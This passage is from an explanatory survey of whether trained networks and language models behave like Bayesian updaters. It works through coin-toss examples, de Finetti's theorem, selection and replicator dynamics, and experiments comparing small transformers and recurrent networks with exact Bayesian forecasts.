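This is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities. The prior is the distribution from which the designer drew the tasks. Genewein and colleagues express a network's excess loss as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of π from ξ, the expected value of log(ξ/π), which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Ben's divergence is 0.096 bits, the excess loss of his forecasts over Ada's.

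Greaves and Wallace proved the same result using the agent's prior in place of the designer's sampling distribution. Using the sampling distribution removes some of the objections to their argument. Sequences are now weighted by how often they appear in training, so the argument doesn't need to explain why an agent should judge plans by its own prior. There is also no gap between planning to update and updating, because a trained network with fixed parameters is itself a function from histories to forecasts and can't adopt a plan and later abandon it.

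However, the network's forecasts depend heavily on how often the designer picks each coin. If the designer picks the 0.8 coin nine times in ten, the best forecast of heads on the second toss is about 0.78 after a head and 0.62 after a tail. The network learns whatever prior is built into its training data, and the proof doesn't guarantee that this prior suits the coins it has to forecast later.

### How a trained network can fall short

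A network may not be able to reach the minimum. The brackets can take their lowest values together only if the network can give a different forecast after each history. A network that can't retain the first toss can do no better than Ben's 0.5. Even a large enough network may not reach the minimum, because training improves the weights in small steps and can stall at a worse setting.

Training also uses a finite sample. If only ten sequences begin with a head and eight of them continue with another, the loss on those data is lowest when the network gives a second head a probability of 0.8. The variety of tasks matters as well as the number of sequences. If the designer wants the network to handle any bias but generates every sequence from the same five coins, the best predictor for that training has a prior confined to those five coins, however many sequences there are.

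Finally, the test inputs have to resemble the training inputs. A mistaken forecast adds to the training loss in proportion to the probability of the history that precedes it. A fair coin lands heads exactly 50 times in its first 100 tosses about 8% of the time, but the probability of this in training on Ada's two coins is about 16 in a trillion. Conditionalization still prescribes a forecast of 0.5 after such a history, but training puts almost no pressure on the network to give it. Test inputs can also differ from training inputs in length. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that forecasts got worse on sequences longer than those used in training, which would not happen to a program that applied Bayes' theorem at every step.

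### From artificial tasks to language

According to the same paper, Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed in 2019 that meta-training on log loss leads to *amortized* Bayesian inference. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network then handles each new case with a quick calculation.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical method. A designer writes a program that generates artificial data sets from a chosen prior, then trains a network to predict one hidden answer in each. Given a real data set, the network returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution. This method needs only the ability to draw samples from the prior, whereas standard approximation methods need a formula for the relative probability of each hypothesis.

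Ordinary text may have a similar effect on a language model, even though nobody sets out to meta-train it in this way. When a prompt gave Einstein's nationality as German and Gandhi's as Indian, then ended with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. This is *in-context learning*, in which a trained model adapts to a task from its input alone, with its weights fixed. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain it by assuming that a hidden "concept", such as the usual form of a short biography, governs each training document. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt.

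Prompts don't look like documents. A biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples in a prompt provide misleading evidence, while the examples themselves provide useful evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that if each example's evidence for the right concept outweighs the possible distortion at the joins, the posterior weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's top answer becomes the best one available.

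Their proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, which sets aside limits on capacity, data and optimisation. It also covers only which answer the model rates most probable, and a model could get that right while giving the answer an inaccurate probability. Genewein and colleagues accept that large models may fall short of the ideal in all these ways but expect them to approach it as they improve. The theorem supports that expectation only for inputs that the training data cover well.

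### Counts in place of hypotheses

Like the device that forecasts Ada's coin from a tally, a network can reach the Bayesian forecast without representing a single hypothesis. The numbers of heads and tails are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing to what they reveal about the source. The prior determines how the counts become a forecast:

| Tosses so far | Forecast of a head if the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 | Forecast of a head if every bias is equally likely |
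|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecasts in the last column follow the formula (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) train networks on both of these priors and explain how a transformer, the design behind most language models, could imitate the Bayesian answer. One part of the network, called attention, selects earlier inputs and adds up the relevant counts. Another part learns to turn those counts into forecasts, and neither part has to multiply a prior by a likelihood. More complicated sources have less convenient statistics, and Feder and Urbanke expect imitation to fail when a network is too small to keep track of those statistics.

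An even simpler mechanism can learn the right odds. In *Hebbian Learning of Bayes Optimal Decisions*, Nessler, Pfeiffer and Maass study a single connection of strength w between two model neurons. Suppose the input neuron fires when the first toss lands heads and the output neuron fires when the second does. When both fire, w rises by a small amount proportional to 1 + e⁻ʷ. When only the input fires, w falls by a small amount proportional to 1 + eʷ. The rises and falls balance when eʷ equals the odds of a second head given a first, here 0.68 to 0.32. The rule uses only the connection's current strength and whether each neuron fired.

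Good forecasts reveal little about the mechanism or prior that produced them, because many mechanisms and many priors can lead to the same forecasts. Imagine someone who believes that a coin has two heads with probability 0.18, two tails with probability 0.18, and is otherwise fair. Their forecasts would match Ada's for each of the first three tosses, whatever the results. The forecasts would first differ at the fourth toss, where, after three heads, Ada would give heads a probability of 0.79 and the other person would give it 0.85. Training a network on sequences of three tosses therefore could not favour one prior over the other. For this reason, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) warn in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* against inferring a network's implicit posterior from its predictions alone.

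### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti showed when we can attribute a prior to a predictor, using a condition that refers only to its forecasts. Suppose the probability Ada gives a sequence of coin tosses depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so a head followed by a tail gets the same probability as a tail followed by a head. Forecasts with this property are *exchangeable*. De Finetti proved that if a predictor's probabilities are coherent, and exchangeable for sequences of every length, they match those of someone who has a prior over an unknown chance of heads and believes the tosses are independent given that chance.

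To see why, take the first N tosses, where N is very large, and suppose we know how many are heads. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those heads equally probable, so the first few tosses behave like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with the same proportion of heads. Removing a few balls from a huge urn hardly changes that proportion, so as N grows, the draws become independent, each with a chance of heads equal to the proportion. The predictor's probabilities for the possible proportions form the prior.

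The condition on length rules out some forecasters. Cleo gives a head then a tail a probability of 0.34, and a tail then a head the same, so her forecasts for two tosses are exchangeable. But if the chance of heads is θ, the probability of a head then a tail is θ(1 − θ), which never exceeds 0.25. No prior over θ gives her 0.34, so her forecasts can't remain exchangeable over an unlimited sequence. In general, seeing a head never makes an exchangeable predictor of such a sequence less confident of another head. Ben's forecasts meet the condition because they match those of someone certain that the coin is fair. Like the complete class theorem, de Finetti's theorem derives a prior from behaviour without showing that the prior is a good one.

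The tosses in each training sequence are exchangeable, so a perfectly trained network's forecasts will be too. Aswadi and colleagues use this to recover the prior a network has learned. They extend a sequence by sampling each new toss from the network's forecast, record the final proportion of heads, and repeat. With Ada's prior, the proportion would settle near 0.8 in about half of the long runs and near 0.2 in the others. With the rival prior that agrees with hers for three tosses, 18% of the runs would be all heads.

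Order matters in language, and in a coin that tends to alternate. A theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman covers some of these cases. It applies if the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol comes right after any given symbol, and if every symbol keeps recurring. The predictor then acts as if it had a prior over the chances of moving from one symbol to the next.

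### Learning from reward

Training by reward evaluates acts instead of forecasts, and an act can affect what the system observes. Suppose that in each of two rounds Ada may buy a ticket for 55 pence that pays £1 if the coin lands heads, and that the coin is tossed only if she buys. Her forecast of heads on the first toss is 0.5, so the first ticket loses 5 pence on average. After a head, her forecast rises to 0.68, so a second ticket gains 68 − 55 = 13 pence on average.

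| Policy | Expected return (pence) |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 |
| Buy in both rounds | −10 |
| Buy once, then again only after a head | −5 + 0.5 × 13 = +1.5 |

A system trained to maximise its total return over many such games, each with a new coin, would do best to buy the first ticket at a loss because the result gives it information about the coin. If training counted only the return from the current round, the system would never buy a ticket and would learn nothing about the coin.

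The general argument again groups outcomes by history. The probability of a history now depends partly on the policy's choices. But the policy can't see the task, so after the same history it makes the same choices whichever task it is in. Those choices multiply the probability of the history by the same factor under every task, so the factor cancels when we calculate how probable each task is given the history, leaving the posterior weights. We can then work backwards from the last round to show that the best policy always chooses the act with the highest expected remaining return under the posterior, including the value of what the act would reveal. This calculation also assumes that the return after one history doesn't depend on what the policy would do after another. That assumption can fail when a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

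Reward constrains a system's probabilities less tightly than log loss does. Buying the second ticket after a head is right at any credence above 0.55, so training at that one price would reward credences of 0.68 and 0.90 equally. Training at many prices would narrow the range of credences that lead to the right choices.

Nessler and colleagues adapt their rule for adjusting connections to this setting by making it depend on reward. They use it to model an experiment in which monkeys saw four shapes and then chose between a red target and a green one. Each shape had a fixed weight, and the four weights added up to the logarithm of the odds that the red target would give a reward. The rule learned those weights from rewards alone.

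### Natural selection

Selection might do to animals what training does to networks. Samir Okasha's *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* examines this with an animal that forages where there may be a snake or a leopard. The payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
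| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The animal receives a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is present, but not which kind. If it stays put whatever the signal, it averages 5 offspring. If it stays when the signal is safe and otherwise flees, which guards against the worst outcome, it averages 5.67. Given an unsafe signal, the probability of a snake is 2/3, so climbing averages 8/3 offspring and fleeing only 4/3. An animal that stays when the signal is safe and climbs when it is unsafe therefore averages 6.33.

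Okasha proves that a policy has the highest expected number of offspring if and only if, after each signal, it takes an action that maximises the expected number conditional on that signal. The proof splits the sum over signals, as in the derivation from advance plans, and uses frequencies in the environment as the prior. The signals can be unreliable, because the calculation conditions on having received them. Unlike Peter Brown and Patrick Maher in their arguments for conditionalization, Okasha doesn't assume that the animal has beliefs or a rule for updating them. An animal that climbs whenever it receives an "unsafe" signal follows the best policy just as well as one that represents probabilities, and the theorem doesn't show when selection would produce an animal that represents them.

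Okasha also shows that the argument can fail when many animals share the same risk, such as a harsh winter, rather than mostly facing separate ones, such as meeting a snake. Suppose mild and harsh years are equally common. A risky type leaves 3 offspring in a mild year and 0.5 in a harsh one, while a cautious type always leaves 1.4. The risky type has the higher average, 1.75. But over one mild year and one harsh year, its numbers grow by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the cautious type's grow by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so the cautious type will eventually take over.

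In the long run, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of yearly growth, and this can break separability across evidence. If animals of one type receive different signals in the same year, the type's growth depends on their combined offspring, and the logarithm of a total doesn't split into one term per signal. The value of responding well to one signal then depends on how animals that received another signal respond. Okasha reports that in such conditions the best behaviour treats bad years as more probable than they are. Measuring each animal's offspring as a share of the whole population's would restore the argument, but an animal is unlikely to be able to track that share. Okasha concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, though the case is "not watertight".

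### Populations that follow Bayes' rule

Selection resembles Bayesian updating in another way, which doesn't require any animal to respond to evidence. In the *replicator equation*, a standard model of selection, each type's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness:

new xᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ / (average f).

This is Bayes' theorem if we read shares as prior probabilities and fitness as the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

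Suppose a population contains two equally common types of organism. When Ada's coin lands heads, each organism of the first type leaves 1.6 offspring and each of the second leaves 0.4. When it lands tails, the first type leaves 0.4 and the second 1.6. After one head, the types' shares of the population are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as Ada's credences in the two biases. The shares have changed as conditionalization requires, although no organism has changed its behaviour or learned anything about the coin.

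Shalizi treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. Fitness in the equation can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the probability of evidence under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. Showing that a process obeys the equation therefore doesn't show that it is Bayesian. The basic equation also leaves out mutation, so an absent type stays absent, just as conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero.

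*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) argues that mutation breaks the analogy, and proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control for its offspring. Mutation does break the match with a single use of Bayes' theorem, but *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) matches it to another step in Bayesian reasoning, which allows for possible changes before the next forecast. Suppose that after each toss there is a 0.1 probability that somebody swaps Ada's coin for the other one. After a head, she should lower her credence in the 0.8 coin from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before forecasting the next toss. A mutation rate of 10% between the two types would change their shares in the same way. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker,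 2025) establishes a similar match for change in continuous time. Iacovacci's point about population size is harder to answer, because in a small population chance alone can eliminate the fitter type.

The same equation describes some forms of trial-and-error learning by a single agent, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes. The shares are then the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, and payoffs replace fitness. Acts with high payoffs become more probable, but these probabilities are tendencies to act and need not be credences.

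## How closely small trained networks match the Bayesian answer

Training on log loss favours the posterior predictive distribution, but a real network may not reach it. To measure the gap, researchers train small networks on artificial tasks where they can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, then compare it with each network's forecast after the same observations. The networks usually come very close, and some of the exceptions follow a pattern.

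### Recurrent networks on coins and slot machines

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) was an early comparison of this kind. It trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten forecasting tasks, including coins and noisy measurements. In four other tasks, the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Like Ada with her two tickets, it sometimes had to accept a worse bet to gain information. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new coin or pair of machines.

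The trained networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. On the slot machines, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of choices because several policies can be equally good, and the rewards matched too. Networks that started from different random weights behaved in much the same way after training.

It was harder to show that the networks reached these forecasts in the same way. Ada needs only the numbers of heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into statistics like these, and a Bayesian forecast based on the translation matched the first network's forecast. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because one pair of counts can correspond to several memory states. Head-tail-head and tail-head-head carry the same information about a coin, but a recurrent network may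 store them differently, and the training loss doesn't penalise this.

The successful translation is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the slot-machine tasks an untrained network's memory often translated about as well as a trained network's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network already gives every history its own memory state, so the translator does the counting. Recovering the counts from a trained network's memory therefore doesn't show that the network keeps a count.

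### What a prior is worth in bits

Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on Ada's two coins and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on tosses of the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. Someone who knows only two biases are possible should forecast these tosses better than someone who thinks every bias equally likely. Over 256 forecasts on the test sequences, this advantage was 2.290 bits for exact Bayesian forecasters, and the first transformer beat the second by 2.293 bits, each with a standard error of 0.015. On sequences drawn the same way as its training data, the first transformer lost about 0.002 bits more than Ada over 256 forecasts, while Ben loses 0.096 bits more than Ada on the second toss alone.

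In a harder task, each symbol stands for a pair, such as one of two colours and one of eight shapes. The next colour depends only on the current colour, and the next shape only on the current shape. Each sequence uses a new random table to assign the 16 pairs to symbols, so a predictor has to work out from the sequence which symbols share a colour or a shape. This helps because learning how two colours and eight shapes follow one another takes much less evidence than learning how 16 unrelated symbols do. The exact Bayesian calculation averages over about 259 million possible tables.

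Feder and Urbanke measured each predictor's *regret*, which is its expected extra loss compared with someone who knows the table and all the transition probabilities. They trained each kind of network twice:

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) | Total excess over Bayes in 1,024 forecasts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | none | 0.038 | 0 |
| Two layers | 6.4 | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
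| Two layers | 25.6 | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| Four layers | 25.6 | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 symbols as unrelated has a regret of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer networks had gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks had learned nearly all of it, but they also had about 48 times as many parameters, so depth alone may not explain the improvement. Chance also affected the results, since the two four-layer networks differed only in their random starting points and training samples, yet one had almost twice the regret of the other.

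Even the eight-layer networks did worse earlier in the sequence. After 256 symbols their regret exceeded the Bayesian figure by 0.022 to 0.025 bits, about ten times the excess after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the calculation is hardest to imitate at this stage. The evidence has ruled out many tables but has not singled one out, so the forecast depends on averaging the remaining tables accurately.

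### Predicting where a network will go wrong

A low average loss could come from a method that resembles Bayesian updating only on familiar sequences. Feder and Urbanke therefore ran four more tests without retraining the networks. In each, they calculated what a Bayesian with the training prior would do and compared that with what the network did.

For the first test, they took a network trained on 64 symbols with a fixed table of pairs, and shuffled the labels. Neither the network nor the Bayesian calculation had any way of allowing for this, so both went on reading each symbol by the old table. Read that way, the two parts of a pair, U and V, no longer develop independently. If U′ and V′ are the next values, a predictor that treats the parts separately must eventually lose

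H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

bits per symbol, where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left about X once Y is known. For one group of sources, this comes to 2.237 bits given an unlimited history. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian regret was 2.299 bits and the network's was 2.309. The network went on making an expensive mistake, and it was the mistake its training prior implied.

The second test replaced the transition probabilities for one or both parts of the pair after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor assumes that sources never change, so it adapts slowly. Two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one, because it learns about the two parts separately. In one group of sources, the network's extra regret after two changes was 0.350 bits, and twice its extra regret after one change is 0.345 bits. Any predictor that treats the parts separately and alike would show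 the same doubling, so this result alone is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. The total regrets after two changes are better evidence, at 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

The other two tests used the kinds of source the networks had trained on, but looked only at forecasts made at particular points in a sequence. One test looked at the first appearance of a symbol, before the sequence has shown what tends to follow it. If all symbols tend to be followed by the same few others, a Bayesian can still use what has followed the other symbols. In one such case, the Bayesian forecast beat an even guess by 0.799 bits, and the network beat it by 0.793. If symbols share no such tendency, the best forecast is an even guess, and another network trained on sources of that kind came very close to it.

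The fourth test measured how much prediction improves with copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current symbol the last time it appeared. Feder and Urbanke compared a network trained on ordinary sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn how common each symbol was but not what tended to follow it. On sources where order matters, the first network's advantage after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 for the corresponding Bayesian predictors. On sources where order is irrelevant, looking for patterns in the order made both the network and the Bayesian predictor slightly worse.

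In a simpler test, a network did depart clearly from the Bayesian answer. Feder and Urbanke gave the network trained on Ada's two coins tosses of a coin with bias 0.4. Ada would become convinced that it was the 0.2 coin and, in the long run, lose 0.151 bits per toss. After 256 tosses the network was losing 0.130. It did better than Ada because it didn't follow her calculation. This coin's sequences, like a fair coin's, were too rare in its training to shape its forecasts. Such sequences were common in the training data of the network trained on every bias, and that network matched the Bayesian regret on this coin almost exactly.

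### Recovering a network's prior and posterior

Even when a network's forecasts match the Bayesian answer, we can't tell from them which prior it has learned. For example, after seeing two heads, Ada and the person who thinks the coin may be two-headed, two-tailed or fair both forecast a third head with probability 0.76. But Ada assigns probability 0.94 to the 0.8 coin, whereas the other person assigns 0.53 to a two-headed coin and 0.47 to a fair one.

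Aswadi and colleagues can separate such cases with their method for recovering a prior from the proportion of heads in a network's generated tosses. They start each run from the observed tosses instead of from none. After two heads, the proportion of heads in Ada's continuations would settle near 0.8 in 94% of runs and near 0.2 in the rest. The other person's continuations would be all heads in 53% of runs and settle near one half heads in 47%. The distribution of these proportions across runs is each person's posterior. Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a network trained on coins of every bias, starting it with 32 tosses, five of them heads. The distribution they recovered was close to the exact posterior.

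Some comparisons miss even more because they use only the average forecast. Suppose an output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂, and a single observation has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and an output of 1. Aswadi and colleagues compare a bell-shaped prior with one that expects many weights to be zero. After the observation, both give each weight an average of 0.5, so for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 both give an average forecast of zero. But with the bell-shaped prior, values near zero are the most likely, while the other prior produces two peaks, one on each side of zero.

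The recovery method depends on de Finetti's theorem, so it requires forecasts that don't depend on the order of the observations, at least in the long run. A trained network may not meet this condition exactly. If it stores head-tail-head and tail-head-head differently, its forecasts after them may also differ, and the recovered proportions may not represent any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify the condition. They relied instead on agreement with known answers, which they found for sequences like those in training. When they tested a network on unfamiliar problems with unknown weights, the recovered posterior matched neither of the two calculated for comparison. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both or the method had failed.

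### Differences between network designs

The results so far come from transformers and one kind of recurrent network. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared four network designs on three tasks.

The first task is elimination. A secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 different outputs, and the sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, and the correct forecast for a new input gives each of them a probability of 1/8. In the second task, a hidden state moves at random among five values and each observation depends on the current value, so the network has to allow for movement between observations, as Ada does when somebody may swap her coin. The third task lists 16 pairs of symbols and then asks for the partners of some of them. For the first two tasks, Agarwal and colleagues report the average error in the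 forecast's *entropy*, its overall uncertainty in bits:

| Design | Elimination (error in bits) | Hidden state (error in bits) | Recall (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mikulik and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent design. Mamba is a newer recurrent design in which the current input controls what the memory keeps. The feedforward network receives the whole sequence at once but has no memory or attention.

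Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformers' full forecasts with the exact ones. The divergence was about 0.001 bits or less on the first two tasks. They explain the table by distinguishing three abilities. All the designs except the feedforward network can accumulate evidence about something fixed, which fits the LSTMs' earlier success with coins. The LSTM could not keep its probabilities up to date as the hidden state changed, or look up an earlier item by its content. Mamba could keep its probabilities up to date, but was slower and less reliable at looking up items by content.

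This explanation fits the results, but the hidden-state comparison depends on tuning. A transformer of nearly the same size, tuned for that task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, more than 600 times smaller than the error of the transformer in the table and far below Mamba's. So tuning can matter more than the difference between these two designs. Agarwal and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion about LSTMs to what the networks learned under this training procedure.

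A close match at the training length does not show that a network has learned a procedure that works on longer sequences. The tuned transformer had learned such a procedure, since its error grew only to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training. A variant without attention in its top two layers had not learned one, although it was also accurate at the training length. Its error rose from 0.0016 bits there to 1.79 bits on the longer sequences.

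### Generalising beyond the training tasks

A different kind of departure appears when every training sequence comes from a limited set of tasks, such as five coins with biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A *memorising* predictor gives prior probability only to those five biases. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns nearly all its probability to the 0.6 coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.60. A *generalising* predictor, which initially treats every bias as equally likely, gives 0.70. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, but the generalising one does better on new coins.

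In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a transformer comes to resemble the memorising predictor or the generalising one. In their tasks, an output is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and the network must estimate the weights from at most 16 examples. With up to about 64 sets of weights in training, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new weights. As the number of sets increased, it moved towards the generalising predictor, even though this raised its training loss.

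Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sets of weights. More training examples of each set moved the network towards memorising below that threshold and further towards generalising above it. They concluded that Bayesian inference with the training tasks as its prior can't fully explain how these networks learn from examples.

At intermediate numbers of training tasks, networks often generalise first and memorise later, a pattern called *transient generalisation*. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reproduced both this pattern and the shift towards generalising as tasks become more numerous. They used regression, a classification task, and urns of coloured balls. Longer training improved performance on the training tasks but worsened it on new ones. Aswadi and colleagues found both effects in the posteriors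 they recovered. In their urn experiments, the shift towards generalising appeared in the posteriors after 16 draws but not in the forecasts.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain these patterns by treating training itself as Bayesian inference. The hypotheses are now the two predictors, each of which is already Bayesian about the task in front of it. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

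γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔC.

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average training loss, and ΔC is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing a program for each predictor together with the data it needs. The memorising program must store every task, so its length grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ determine how fast evidence accumulates, and the constant β determines how heavily complexity counts. The network's forecast should then be an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

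Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later, the advantage in loss overtakes the penalty and the network memorises. The changeover comes when the two terms are equal, at

N* = (ΔC / (γ × ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α)).

If α were 1/2, for example, doubling ΔC would multiply the time to memorise by four. Adding tasks also shrinks ΔL, because a larger set more closely resembles the full range the designer drew from. The time to memorise should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and experiments with urns confirmed this. If the two predictors become nearly identical, the network may never switch.

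With only the three constants fitted to each set of experiments, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fitting. It explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression forecasts across 72 combinations of settings.

### A prior supplied by the network

Whether this behaviour counts as non-Bayesian depends partly on the choice of prior. Raventós and colleagues use the training tasks as the prior, and a network that generalises departs from the Bayesian answer under that prior. But conditionalization doesn't require the prior to come from any particular source. The generalising predictor is exactly Bayesian for someone who considers every set of weights possible. On Wurgaft and colleagues' account, a preference for simple predictors leads the network to this predictor.

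The danger in this reply is that we can rationalise almost anything by choosing a suitable prior, as the complete class theorem let us do even for Ben's habit of always guessing 0.8. Wurgaft and colleagues' account is more constrained, because they estimate complexity separately from the network's behaviour and use one formula for many training runs. However, they fit the weight given to complexity afterwards, and found that it falls as the network gets wider. They also acknowledge that the length of a compressed program is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer.

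Their formula also departs from Bayes' rule in how it weighs evidence. If training were conditionalization, each new sequence would add the same amount to the log odds on average, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. In the fitted formula it grows more slowly, as N^(1 − α). Training therefore resembles updating from a prior that favors simplicity, except that each new piece of evidence gets less weight than the last.

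A network might generalise because it lacks the capacity to store all the tasks, rather than because of a prior. Transient generalisation counts against this explanation at intermediate numbers of tasks, since a network that memorises later must have had the capacity to do so from the start. In general, enough evidence overturns a preference but can't overcome a capacity limit. Feder and Urbanke's networks show both patterns on the task with hidden colours and shapes. Quadrupling the training of one two-layer network cut its excess regret only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests a limit. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network cut its excess regret from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, which suggests it was still learning.

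The same reasoning applies to the threshold. If networks generalise above it only because of a preference for simplicity, enough training should make them memorise instead. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion, having found a slow drift towards memorising in urn experiments with many tasks. If the same drift occurs in regression, the threshold depends on how long the network trains. The disagreement remains open because the experiments used different tasks.

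Another way to test whether a network's prior comes only from its tasks is to change the network, keep the tasks fixed, and see whether the prior changes. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks need more tasks before they generalise, and that a stronger penalty on large weights lowers the number needed. Both results fit a preference for simplicity that depends on the network and how it is trained.

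Feder and Urbanke propose a more direct test, using networks trained on several families of sources. The test would use sequences that support two families about equally and compare the weight the network gives each family with the exact Bayesian weights. If the network consistently leaned towards the family whose forecasts it can represent more easily, that would be evidence that its design supplies a prior.

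Even this would not show that training updates that prior by Bayes' rule. One could test that by training copies of a network on the same sequences in different orders. Conditionalization gives the same posterior whatever the order of the evidence, so if the copies ended up with different preferences between memorising and generalising, no prior over the two predictors could explain the difference.

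## How language models revise probabilities in practice

Researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for those small networks because they had designed the training tasks. They can't do this for a large language model, because its training text mixes many sources in unknown proportions, so nobody knows which prior the training rewards. Prompts also aren't samples from that text, and may be unlike anything in it. After training with log loss, developers train the model to follow instructions, please human raters and solve problems with checkable answers, and the theorem about log loss doesn't cover those objectives.

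A researcher can still give the model a complete problem, prior included, and check its calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with worlds of fictional proteins, in which each class has hidden attributes that experiments measure imperfectly. After each result, they compared the model's probabilities for the classes with the exact posterior. Models that answered directly generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. In a harder version, where the posterior had no formula, models that could write and run code came close to the correct posterior.

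These models were calculating from a prior they had been given, as Ada does when she works through her table. Their success doesn't show how a model's probabilities behave when nobody supplies a prior. To study that, researchers look for properties that a Bayesian's probabilities must have whatever the prior is.

### Drift without new evidence

A Bayesian can't expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, which statisticians call the *martingale property*. Before the first toss, Ada gives the second toss a 0.5 chance of landing heads. She is equally likely to move to 0.68 after a head or to 0.32 after a tail, and those average to 0.5. A forecaster who also starts at 0.5 but would move to 0.68 after a head and only to 0.40 after a tail violates the property. Those average to 0.54, so the forecaster would expect the forecast to rise even before seeing the first toss.

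To test a language model, researchers let it generate new observations from its own forecasts, add them to the prompt as if they were data, and see whether its average forecast changes. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models drifted outside that range. When the data were measurements with bell-shaped errors, every model tested except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. In the coin tests, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest this may be because only the later two had been trained to follow instructions.

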